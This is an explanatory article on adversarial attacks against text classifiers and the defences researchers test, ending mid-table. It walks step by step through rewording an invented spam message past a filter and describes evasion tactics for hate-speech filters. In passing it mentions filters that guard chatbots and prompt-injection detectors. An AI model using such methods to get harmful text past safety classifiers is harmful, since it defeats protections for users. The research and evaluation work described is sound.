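# What still keeps text classifiers from being robust enough to deploy

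## How text classifiers are attacked, defended and judged fit for use

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to keep spam and phishing out of inboxes, social networks use them to find abuse and misinformation, and companies that run AI chatbots use them to stop requests for dangerous information. In each case, some people want to get their texts past the filter, and they can reword a message until it gets through. Since the late 2010s, researchers have published many such attacks on neural networks and many defences against them. A defence that scores well on a benchmark may still not make a classifier fit for use, because the score often doesn't account for the attacker's resources or for how many legitimate messages the filter stops by mistake.

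### Scores, thresholds and adversarial examples

Most modern classifiers produce numbers first and a label second. Given a text $x$, the model computes a score $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each possible label $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. The scores add up to 1, and the usual rule picks the label with the highest one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

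A filter with only two labels, "spam" and "harmless", needs just one score per message. Its operator chooses a threshold, the score above which the filter flags a message. With the threshold at 0.5, a message that scores 0.51 goes to the junk folder and one that scores 0.49 reaches the inbox. The operator can move the threshold without retraining the model.

An adversarial example is a text altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although its correct label has not changed. In one example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a film-review classifier built on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", it rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

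It is easy to forget that an attack must leave the correct label unchanged. Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025), in *Adversarial natural language processing*, illustrate word-level attacks by changing "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible". A classifier that switches from positive to negative on that change is correct. This is a minor error in a survey, but it can inflate an attack's reported success when a program makes thousands of swaps and nobody reads the results.

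Researchers therefore need a condition that a computer can check. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, call an altered text $X_{adv}$ valid if

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

Here $F$ is the classifier, $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a function that rates the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity allowed. The similarity score is a proxy for whether a human reader would still give the text the same label, but it can be high even when the meaning has changed.

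### The four components of an attack

Morris and colleagues analyzed 16 published attacks and found the same four components in each. The goal function determines whether an attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong label; for a spam filter with two labels, these goals are the same. The transformation defines the changes the attacker may make, such as swapping a word for a synonym or a letter for a look-alike from another alphabet. The constraints rule out some of the resulting texts, such as those with too many changed words. The search method determines the order in which the attacker tries the remaining changes.

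The components are largely interchangeable, as four attacks from the collection by Morris and colleagues illustrate. Three of the attacks use a word embedding, which gives each word a position in a space where related words lie close together.

| Attack | Goal | Allowed changes | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Any wrong label | Swap a word for a neighbour in an embedding built for synonyms | Word distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
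| Genetic attack (2018) | Any wrong label | Same as TextFooler | Word distance, share of words changed, fluency | Genetic algorithm |
| DeepWordBug | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Insert, delete, swap or substitute characters | Number of character edits | Greedy, most important words first |
| HotFlip | Any wrong label | Swap a word, guided by the model's gradients | Word similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search |

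HotFlip is a white-box attack because it needs the model's internals to compute gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to small changes in the input. The other three can run as black-box attacks, using only the model's outputs. This difference is part of the threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. Those resources include the query budget, the number of times the attacker may submit a text and see the result.

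Looser constraints on how an attack may change a text produce higher success rates but worse text. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, conclude that two attacks with different constraints cannot be ranked by success rate. An attack may score higher than TextFooler only because it applies a looser definition of a synonym.

### A greedy search on one sentence

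TextFooler, an attack introduced by Jin and colleagues, is simple enough to follow by hand. In this example, whose message and scores are all invented, a spam filter with a threshold of 0.5 gives "Claim your free prize before midnight" a spam score of 0.96. The attacker can submit texts and read their scores but cannot see inside the filter.

The search first finds which words matter most by deleting each word in turn, submitting the remaining text and recording how far the score falls. Deleting "prize" lowers the score by 0.34, to 0.62. The score is 0.71 without "free", 0.85 without "Claim" and 0.94 without "midnight". TextFooler skips stop words such as "your" and "before", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. It therefore attacks "prize" first, then "free", "Claim" and "midnight".

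TextFooler then looks for replacements. For "prize", the embedding offers "award", "reward", "trophy" and "prized". The part-of-speech check removes "prized", which is an adjective, and the other three pass the similarity check. They give the message scores of 0.74, 0.81 and 0.78, all above the threshold, so the search keeps the word with the lowest score, "award", and moves on to "free". "Complimentary" brings the score to 0.58 and "gratis" to 0.63, while "unpaid" fails the similarity check and is never tried on the classifier. The search keeps "complimentary". For "Claim", both "Collect" (0.44) and "Request" (0.39) flip the label. When at least one candidate does this, TextFooler picks the successful candidate closest in meaning to the original, here "Collect", rather than the one with the lowest score.

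| Step | Text | Spam score | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Claim your free prize before midnight | 0.96 | 1 |
| Rank the words | (six versions, each with one word missing) | 0.62 at the lowest | 7 |
| Replace "prize" | Claim your free award before midnight | 0.74 | 10 |
| Replace "free" | Claim your complimentary award before midnight | 0.58 | 12 |
| Replace "Claim" | Collect your complimentary award before midnight | 0.44 | 14 |

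The filter now passes a message that any recipient would still call spam. On real data the search takes longer, because TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms for each word. Jin and colleagues ran it against a BERT classifier on film reviews averaging 20 words. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, so the attack succeeded on about 87% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. It changed about one word in six and used 166 queries per review on average. Fake-news articles averaging 885 words took 4,403 queries each.

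A greedy search never revisits a choice. If "trophy" had worked better with "complimentary" than "award" did, the search would have missed that combination. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step, and genetic algorithms evolve a population of them. Both can find solutions that a greedy search misses, but they usually need more queries. So when a greedy attack fails on a text, a more thorough search may still find an adversarial version.

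### Why text differs from images

The theory of adversarial examples developed around images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who can change every pixel of a picture by at most a small amount. If that limit is small enough, a person will not notice the change, so the limit alone ensures that the correct label stays the same.

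Changes to text are discrete, and even a small one can alter its meaning. There is no word one hundredth of the way from "free" to "complimentary". An attacker can take a small step in the embedding space, but it usually ends at a point that matches no word, and the nearest real word may not fit the sentence. Roth and colleagues show how a single word can change the meaning by replacing "exercise" with "medication" in "The doctor recommended regular exercise to improve health". The sentence is still grammatical, but the advice is different. Ordinary embeddings make such changes in meaning likely because they place words used in similar contexts close together, including opposites like "fast" and "slow". TextFooler uses an embedding adjusted to push opposites apart, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

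Inserting invisible characters, or replacing Latin letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, changes the classifier's input but not the text a reader sees. These changes are the closest text equivalent to an imperceptible change in an image. An operator can undo many of them by converting every character to a standard form before classification.

For everything else, researchers use automatic measures such as the number of edits, sentence similarity and fluency. Roth and colleagues warn that these often correlate poorly with human judgement, and that many supposed adversarial examples are ungrammatical or have changed their true label. Real attackers also work under different constraints. A spammer can use any wording that sells something, and has no reason to stay close to an original text. A rule that allows only synonym swaps can therefore accept attacks that change the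 meaning as valid, while excluding most of what a real attacker would do.

### Families of defence

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts most published defences into adversarial training, control of the altered input, and certification. The second group includes both repairing a text and detecting tampering. Repair and detection are worth separating because they fail in different ways.

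Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked texts, or on approximations of them, as well as on ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a min-max problem, which in slightly simpler notation is:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \operatorname*{average}_{(x,\,y)} \; \max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathrm{Loss}_{\theta}(x', y)$$

In this expression, the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer on an input gets worse, and $A(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may produce. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the version $x'$ with the largest loss. The average is taken over these worst-case losses for examples $x$ with correct labels $y$. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that average as small as possible. If the loss on an example is small for every allowed change, none of those changes can fool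 the model.

That guarantee holds only if the inner search finds the worst case. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that it comes close for images. They restarted a gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. For text, $A(x)$ is finite but enormous. A 20-word message with ten possible substitutes per word has $11^{20}$ versions, roughly $7 \times 10^{20}$. Developers either run a search like TextFooler during training, which is slow and incomplete, or shift the embeddings directly, which is fast but produces inputs that don't correspond to any actual text.

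Morris and colleagues measured the effect of adversarial training on an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. They trained it on 3,000 sentences from film reviews. Without adversarial training, it classified 77.30% of unaltered test sentences correctly and 2.23% under attack by TextFooler. Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under that attack to 29.63% but cut accuracy on unaltered sentences to 61.85%, on a task where guessing gets about half right. Training for 75 passes over the data against DeepWordBug, which introduces typing errors, reduced accuracy on unaltered sentences less, to 73.16%. It raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 23.46% to 44.74%, but under TextFooler only to 13.42%. The model was small, so the exact figures will not carry over to larger ones, but they show that adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered text and that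 its protection depends on which attack the developer trained against.

Some defences clean or rewrite the text before it reaches the classifier, leaving the classifier unchanged. A spelling corrector can undo typing errors. Synonym encoding replaces every word in a cluster of synonyms with one shared code, so a filter receives the same input for "free" and "complimentary". Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a language model to repair altered text. They ran TextFooler on a training set and kept every intermediate and final version of each text. The rewriter learned to turn each version back into the original and to leave unaltered texts alone. On one film-review benchmark, it improved accuracy under attack by more than 4% over the best earlier defence, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered text by 0.5%, compared with 2.5% for that defence. The same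 rewriter, without retraining, also helped a classifier of news topics. All five attacks in the tests came ready-made from a public library, so the results don't show how the rewriter would perform against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

Detectors look for signs that someone has tampered with a text, then block it or send it for review. One method that Goyal and colleagues describe makes several copies of a text, replaces random words in each with synonyms, and takes a vote among the resulting labels. A text nobody has tampered with should keep its label, but an adversarial one often depends on a few exact words and loses its wrong label when they change. A disagreement between the vote and the original label therefore suggests tampering. Other detectors are classifiers that researchers train on large collections of attacked texts. Shaw and colleagues judge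 that detection may have limited power against sophisticated and changing attacks. Detectors also add false alarms to those of the classifier they protect, and an attacker can search for wordings that evade both.

A certified classifier comes with a proof that, for a given text, no change within a stated limit can alter its answer. This proof sets a lower bound on robustness, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound, because a better search might find more errors. As Gupta and colleagues note, certification methods apply only to a specific set of changes, and one well-known method covers only word swaps within a particular synonym embedding. Its guarantee does not extend to typing errors or rewritten sentences.

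### Error rates and rare messages

Accuracy is a poor measure of a filter that looks for something rare. The true positive rate (the share of bad texts that the filter flags) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts that it flags) are more informative. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises both rates.

Suppose a filter has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that 1,000,000 messages arrive, of which 0.1% are malicious. Of the 1,000 malicious messages the filter catches 990. Of the 999,000 harmless ones it flags 9,990. It has then flagged 10,980 messages, and 990 of them, about 9%, deserved it. In general, if a share $\pi$ of all messages is malicious, the share of flags that are right is

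$$\frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. On a benchmark in which half the messages are malicious, the same filter would be right in 99% of its flags. Overall accuracy hides the trouble as well. The filter classifies 99.0% of the million messages correctly, whereas a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. To make even half of the flags right, the operator would have to bring the false positive rate down to about 0.1%.

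Attacks make this worse. The altered spam message above got through with a score of 0.44. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would catch it, but would also flag every harmless message that scores between those values. Any filter can reach perfect robustness by flagging everything, so a claim about robustness means little without the false positive rate at which it holds.

### When a classifier is robust enough

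The EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, with measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", but sets no numerical threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those tied to regulated products. The requirement does not apply to spam filters, because the European Commission classes them as posing minimal or no risk.

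A text classifier is robust enough to deploy if a specified attacker, working within specified limits, succeeds no more than a stated share of the time, at a fixed false positive rate and with delay and expense the operator can accept. For a spam filter, this might mean that a sender who can try each message 100 times, in any wording that still conveys the offer, gets at most 5% of messages into the inbox, while the filter flags no more than one harmless message in 1,000 and delays delivery by no more than 0.05 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how much harm a successful attack can do. Letting 5% of a spammer's messages through is a nuisance, but the same rate could be too high for a chatbot filter meant to block requests for help with a weapon, because one answered request may be all the attacker needs.

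Published results rarely specify every term. Gupta and colleagues observed in 2023 that the field had no established protocol for measuring the robustness of text classifiers, and that allowing an attacker fewer queries is enough to make a defence look better. In the TextFooler result on film reviews, an adversary who can read the classifier's scores and swap synonyms succeeds about 87% of the time, with no limit on queries. The result also has no false positive rate in the sense used for filters, because film reviews are not messages that anyone needs to block.

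## Movie-review classifiers: whether altered texts still mean the same to people

Researchers have tested many attacks on classifiers of film reviews, which are short, public and easy to label as positive or negative. No real adversary is known to depend on getting a film review misread, so researchers use programs to simulate one. A program can check whether the classifier's answer has changed, but not whether the correct label has stayed the same. Jin and colleagues described their TextFooler attack as preserving meaning, grammar and the category that people would assign. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports that the human evaluation behind that description had two participants, compared with 378 in its own study.

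### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-level attacks against classifiers for film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. The classifiers used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The attacks produced 25,283 texts that fooled a classifier, and the researchers drew a pool of 3,168 from these, none longer than 50 words. They found 178 participants through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks, and 200 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies.

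In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant read five original and five altered texts in random order, never two versions of the same text. They labelled each text positive or negative, rated its clarity, and judged whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts, were told how many words the attack had changed, and tried to identify them. Finally, they compared these four texts with the originals and judged whether the meaning had stayed the same.

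In the study, an altered text is valid if people still give it the original's label, and natural if they believe a person wrote it. Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of altered texts and 88.8% of originals. They judged 60.3% of altered texts and 21.4% of originals to be computer-altered. Results varied widely between attacks.

| Attack | Approach | Correct label | Judged computer-altered |
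|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Language model proposes words | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Language model proposes words | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model proposes words | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% |
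| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| None (original texts) | | 88.8% | 21.4% |

BAE and CLARE use a language model to find words that fit a gap in the sentence. After "the acting is", both "superb" and "dreadful" fit, which helps to explain why people labelled these texts with accuracy little better than chance. BAE's texts were also among the least suspicious, so a text can read naturally even when it no longer expresses its original opinion. Texts from the four attacks at the bottom of the list did not differ significantly from the originals. The order of these four means little, since IGA's figure is based on only 88 judgements.

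### Correcting the success rate

An attack's headline success rate counts every text that changes the classifier's answer. A rough correction multiplies it by the share of those texts that people still label correctly. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran four of the nine attacks against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews. Combining their success rates with the survey's validity figures gives the following:

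| Attack | Headline success rate | Correct label in the survey | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 93.5% | 71.1% | 66% |
| PWWS | 92.2% | 74.8% | 69% |
| TextFooler | 90.5% | 85.9% | 78% |
| BAE | 31.5% | 55.4% | 17% |

The correction reverses the order of the top three attacks. BERT-Attack has the highest uncorrected rate, but TextFooler produces the most errors that a person would also call errors.

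This calculation assumes that validity figures from one set of classifiers and texts apply to another. It also attributes every wrong human label to the attack, although participants mislabelled 11.2% of the originals too. Dividing by 0.888, the share of originals they labelled correctly, adjusts for this and raises TextFooler's rate to 88% and BERT-Attack's to 75%. Finally, the calculation counts every invalid success as a failure, but an attack that had to reject an invalid text might have kept searching and found a valid one.

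Guessing pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. With two labels, a reader who can make nothing of a text still picks the right one half the time. Suppose that a share $v$ of BAE's texts is valid, that people label those as accurately as originals, and that they guess on the rest. Then

$$0.554 = 0.888\,v + 0.5\,(1 - v)$$

which gives $v \approx 0.14$. If the invalid texts instead express the opposite opinion as clearly as an original would, people give them the old label only 11.2% of the time, and $v$ comes to about 0.57. The same survey result is therefore compatible with very different amounts of damage to the text.

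Hauser and colleagues applied a stricter test, which required each substitution to preserve meaning and not just the label. Crowd workers rated 100 substitutions from each attack in context, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning survives. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5. If every substitution in a text must pass, and each passes independently, a text with $i$ substitutions is valid with probability $0.24^i$, which is 6% for two changed words and about 1% for three. Averaging over the number of words that each attack changes, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, and about 1% of BAE's.

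TextFooler's success rate on Yelp falls from 90.5% to 78% if the altered text must keep its label, and to about 4% if every substitution must keep its meaning. For a sentiment classifier, keeping the label is the better criterion. Changing "film" to "documentary" alters a review's meaning, but a classifier that then labels a positive review negative has still made a mistake. The conclusion that BERT is robust depends on not counting such mistakes.

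Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, avoided one weakness of these calculations by rerunning the search under tighter rules. They used human ratings to set new thresholds for word and sentence similarity and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues object that the new thresholds also exclude many substitutions that people accept. If so, valid attacks on the film reviews exist more often than the 10.6% success rate suggests.

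### Why similarity scores miss changes in meaning

Most attacks use a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, to check that the altered text keeps its meaning. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so texts whose lists point in nearly the same direction score close to 1. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested a widely used encoder by replacing words in news articles with synonyms, antonyms or random words. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even after several replacements with random common words, the score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while the minimum score that attacks require is often 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee attribute this to most encoders never having learned to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, as an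 adversarial example and its original do.

Of the four attacks that Hauser and colleagues examined, BAE required the highest sentence similarity, 0.936, yet its substitutions received the lowest human ratings. Similarity scores did rise with human approval on average in their data. But an attack tries many candidates and keeps one that both fools the classifier and passes the similarity check, which favours texts on which the check is wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the checks themselves. Chiang and Lee describe its method as swapping words for their antonyms while keeping the encoder's similarity score as high as possible.

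Dictionaries have a different problem, because a word can have several senses. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a lexical database, without checking which sense the sentence uses. In "I highly recommend it", it may replace "recommend" with "urge". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 of its substitutions and found that about 20% matched the original sense, while 75% belonged to a different sense of the word. By WordNet's standard, a typical list of 30 candidates from TextFooler's embedding contained about one synonym of any sense. That standard is strict, though, because people labeled most of TextFooler's texts correctly, so many words that WordNet does not list as synonyms must leave the opinion intact.

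Attack papers still rely on these scores. Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*, cite Chiang and Lee's critique and describe their own output as "indistinguishable from natural language". They list only automatic measures for evaluating it, including a readability formula. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%. They used no human judges beyond their own reading of some examples. In two of the texts they print, BAE turned a "powerful" film into a "short" one, and another attack moved a vote in a news item from Wednesday to Thursday. Two papers do not represent a whole field, but they show that attack papers could still be published without human judges after the 2023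 survey.

Cost is the usual reason for not having people check altered texts. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls manual checks inefficient and expensive. That is true while an attack is searching for alterations, which may take hundreds of checks for each text, but it is a weaker reason to leave people out of the final evaluation. Dyrmishi and colleagues paid £3 per questionnaire on Prolific, or about £600 for 200 participants.

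### Whether an attacker needs natural text

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that much of this concern with quality is misplaced. Someone posting abuse wants to get the insult past the filter and does not mind if the message looks odd. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries over making small changes and producing fluent text. They also assume that the attacker sees only whether a message passes, not the classifier's score.

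To imitate such an attacker, they wrote ROCKET, a program with six simple rules, such as putting a space inside a word or adding harmless words to the message. On a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, compared with 10.4% and 78 queries for TextFooler. On spam emails, no attack in their main comparison succeeded more than 2.2% of the time, and TextFooler's rate was 0.2%. An attack's success on film reviews is thus a poor guide to the danger it poses to another classifier, and rankings of attacks based on a few standard classifiers are of little help in predicting how a particular filter will fail.

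Dyrmishi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that quality matters because fake news, phishing and hate speech all have human readers, so a text that is invalid or visibly machine-made poses no relevant threat. Chen and colleagues partly agree, since they also require the altered text to keep its harmful meaning and concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. The two groups still disagree about whether the text must read naturally, and how much that matters depends on what the attacker needs from the reader.

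An insult works as long as its target understands it. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegal copy of a document, knowing that it was altered to evade detection and not caring as long as they can read it. In both cases the text must be valid but need not be natural. A phishing email, however, has to persuade its recipient that it comes from a bank or an employer, and a fake review has to persuade shoppers that a customer wrote it. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) use these two cases in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* to argue that suspicion still matters. Spam is an intermediate case, because a clumsy advertisement can still sell something but will probably sell less. If only a program reads the text, as when trading software scans news for market sentiment, the text may not need to be valid or natural.

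The survey's 71.9% therefore matters for almost every attacker with a human audience, while the 60.3% matters mainly for those who need the reader's trust. The second figure may also overstate how suspicious people are in everyday reading, because the questionnaire began by explaining computer-altered text and half the texts in its first part were altered. People skimming their email get no such warning, although security training does tell them to look for errors.

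Defenders also can't count on attacks staying easy to spot. Tonni and colleagues had people rate how suspicious texts seemed on a graded scale, then trained a model to predict the ratings. When they used its predictions in an attack, people were less likely to think the resulting texts were computer-generated.

### Attacks that change one word

Changing fewer words gives an attack fewer chances to spoil the text. Xu, in *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, a 2023 dissertation at MIT, reports that replacing a single well-chosen word succeeds about as often as existing attacks that may replace several. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, define the flip capability of a word $w$ as

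$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\text{sentences whose label flips when } w \text{ replaces some word}}{\text{sentences the classifier gets right}}$$

On film reviews, 95% of the words in a BERT classifier's vocabulary could flip the predicted label of at least 12.4% of the sentences. The strongest 0.1% of words could flip as many as 49.4%. These figures include legitimate flips, such as when "awful" replaces "good", because $\kappa$ ignores meaning.

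The attack takes the 50 words with the highest $\kappa$ and tries them in every position of a new sentence. Among the versions that change the classifier's answer, it picks the one with the best combined score for similarity to the original, measured by a sentence encoder, and fluency, measured by BERT acting as a language model. Xu and colleagues then asked people whether the chosen sentence had kept its label.

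| Attack on BERT, film reviews | Success rate | Label kept, according to people | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72.4% | 69% | 50% |
| CLARE | 90.0% | 83% | 75% |
| Single-word attack | 93.5% | 93% | 87% |

TextFooler's 69% is well below the 85.9% in the larger survey, so the human figures depend on the texts and on who judges them. Even so, the single-word result is hard to reconcile with the claim that BERT is robust. Most of the errors can't be explained by the attack having changed the correct label. The attack's main limit is that finding the 50 words requires access to the classifier's gradients. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list and leak it to people without that access.

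### Training on unrealistic examples

If many attacked texts are invalid, training on them might mistrain a classifier. Morris and colleagues compared 7,382 ordinary TextFooler examples with 825 from their stricter version by adding each set to the same film-review training data. Neither set changed robustness significantly. The ordinary examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, and the stricter ones slightly raised it. The ordinary set was about nine times as large, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of example quality.

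Training on larger numbers of rough examples does help against attacks of the same kind. Hauser and colleagues trained a Yelp classifier on random substitutions from TextFooler's embedding, favouring the less similar words. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 90.5% to 29.8%. They then had the classifier vote over eight randomly altered copies of each incoming text, which cut the rate to 4.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 97.1% to 96.6%. Voting also takes eight times as much computation. Hauser and colleagues set the defence's similarity threshold to match the attack's, so the defender knew the attack in advance, whereas in an adaptive test the attacker knows the defence.

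The defence by Xu and colleagues adds no work after training. During training it replaces single words, some chosen at random and others using gradients, and keeps the original label without checking whether the meaning has changed. The single-word attack's success rate against BERT fell from 93.5% to 61.8% on film reviews and from 82.7% to 33.7% on news topics. Against DistilBERT, it stayed at about 73% on film reviews. The training also reduced the success of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE in 20 of 24 comparisons, so training on unrealistic examples gave some protection against attacks not used in training.

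A classifier protected this way learns to keep its answer whichever word changes, so it may also keep it when "good" becomes "awful". Clean accuracy on film reviews fell only from 87.7% to 87.5%, but an ordinary test set would not expose this fault because it rarely contains two reviews that differ in one decisive word.

All of these gains are against programs that swap words. Chen and colleagues found that a leading defence was ineffective against ROCKET's inserted spaces, misspellings and added words.

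## Adversarial training on short reviews: robustness that vanished under a better test

A defence can score well because the attack fails to find texts that would still fool the classifier. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) traced several apparent gains in robustness to this failure. Some of their film-review classifiers withstood TextFooler about three times as often as an undefended one. Almost all of that advantage disappeared when the attacker rescaled the classifiers' scores before searching.

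The main experiments used DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and Rotten Tomatoes, a public collection of single sentences from film reviews. The simulated adversary used four attacks from the library by Morris and colleagues at their default settings: TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and DeepWordBug. The undefended classifier's accuracy was 88.96% on unaltered reviews and 17.82% under attack by TextFooler.

### How extreme confidence hides adversarial examples

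TextFooler relies on small changes in the classifier's confidence to rank the words and choose replacements. Few of these changes flip the label, but the program uses each one to decide what to try next. If the confidence stays at 100% whatever the program changes, it cannot distinguish a useful replacement from a useless one.

A developer can produce such a classifier by changing one number. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each label, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A temperature $T$ divides the logits first:

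$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c / T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i / T)}$$

Here $l_c$ is the logit for label $c$, and the sum runs over all labels. Ordinary classifiers use $T = 1$. Lowering the temperature moves the highest probability towards 100%, while raising it moves all the probabilities closer together, towards 50% when there are two labels. Temperature doesn't change the predicted label, because the largest logit stays the largest.

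In the invented example below, the logit gap is the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative", and the last three columns give the probability of "positive".

| Version of the review | Logit gap | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.05$ | $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tender, gripping film | 3.0 | 95.3% | 100% | 50.00008% |
| (without "tender") | 2.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 50.00007% |
| (without "gripping") | 1.5 | 81.8% | 100% | 50.00004% |
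| A tender, riveting film | 0.9 | 71.1% | 100% | 50.00002% |
| A gentle, riveting film | −0.5 | 37.8% | 0.005% | 49.99999% |

At the ordinary temperature, the search finds that "gripping" matters most, replaces it with "riveting", and flips the label by changing "tender" as well. At a temperature of 0.05, the first four versions all score 100%. Their exact probabilities differ, but they all round to 1 at the precision computers usually use for such scores, about seven significant digits. The scores therefore give the search no basis for starting with "gripping" or keeping "riveting". Yet the classifier mislabels the last version at every temperature.

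Raina and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing how TextFooler ranked the words of each review before and after they sharpened the classifier's confidence. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order. With two labels and exact arithmetic, sharpening would not change the order, so rounding probably did.

Rescaling preserves labels, so it also can't fix a filter's mistakes at a threshold of 0.5. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested rescaling on two detectors of prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in text a chatbot will read. One detector wrongly flagged 38.25% of a set of difficult harmless texts and the other flagged 47.02%, and rescaling changed neither figure. Some filters also change their answer when someone paraphrases a text, and *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) notes that rescaling neither adds nor removes such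 flips at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

### Apparent gains on Rotten Tomatoes

Ordinary adversarial training helped only a little. The best accuracy under TextFooler, 22.36%, came from adding texts altered by DeepWordBug to the training set. When Raina and colleagues instead lowered the undefended model's temperature, its accuracy appeared to reach 54.35%, although it still classified every possible text the same way. On news topics, the same change raised apparent accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79%.

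Training can accidentally have the same effect as a deliberate change of temperature, which is clearly not a defence. Latorre and colleagues developed DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training, for images in 2023. It finds several altered versions of each training example and combines them to decide how to adjust the model. Adapted to text, it appeared to reach 56.54% under TextFooler. Its average confidence on unaltered reviews was 99.97%, compared with 97.08% for the undefended model.

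The cause was a step called gradient normalization, which scales every training update to the same length. Without it, DDi-AT's average confidence was 96.98%. Adding it to the training of an undefended model, with no adversarial training, raised that model's confidence to 99.96% and its apparent accuracy under TextFooler to 47.22%. Updates normally shrink as a model fits its training data. If they stay the same length, the logits probably keep growing long after the model predicts the right labels.

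### What was left after recalibration

An attacker who can read the logits can undo the effect. The simpler of two methods in the study needs a set of ordinary reviews $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and chooses the temperature that makes those labels most probable:

$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log P(y_i \mid x_i; T)$$

The attacker runs TextFooler on a copy of the classifier rescaled by $T_a$, then submits the resulting texts to the original. A text that fools the copy also fools the original, because the two always give the same label.

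| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
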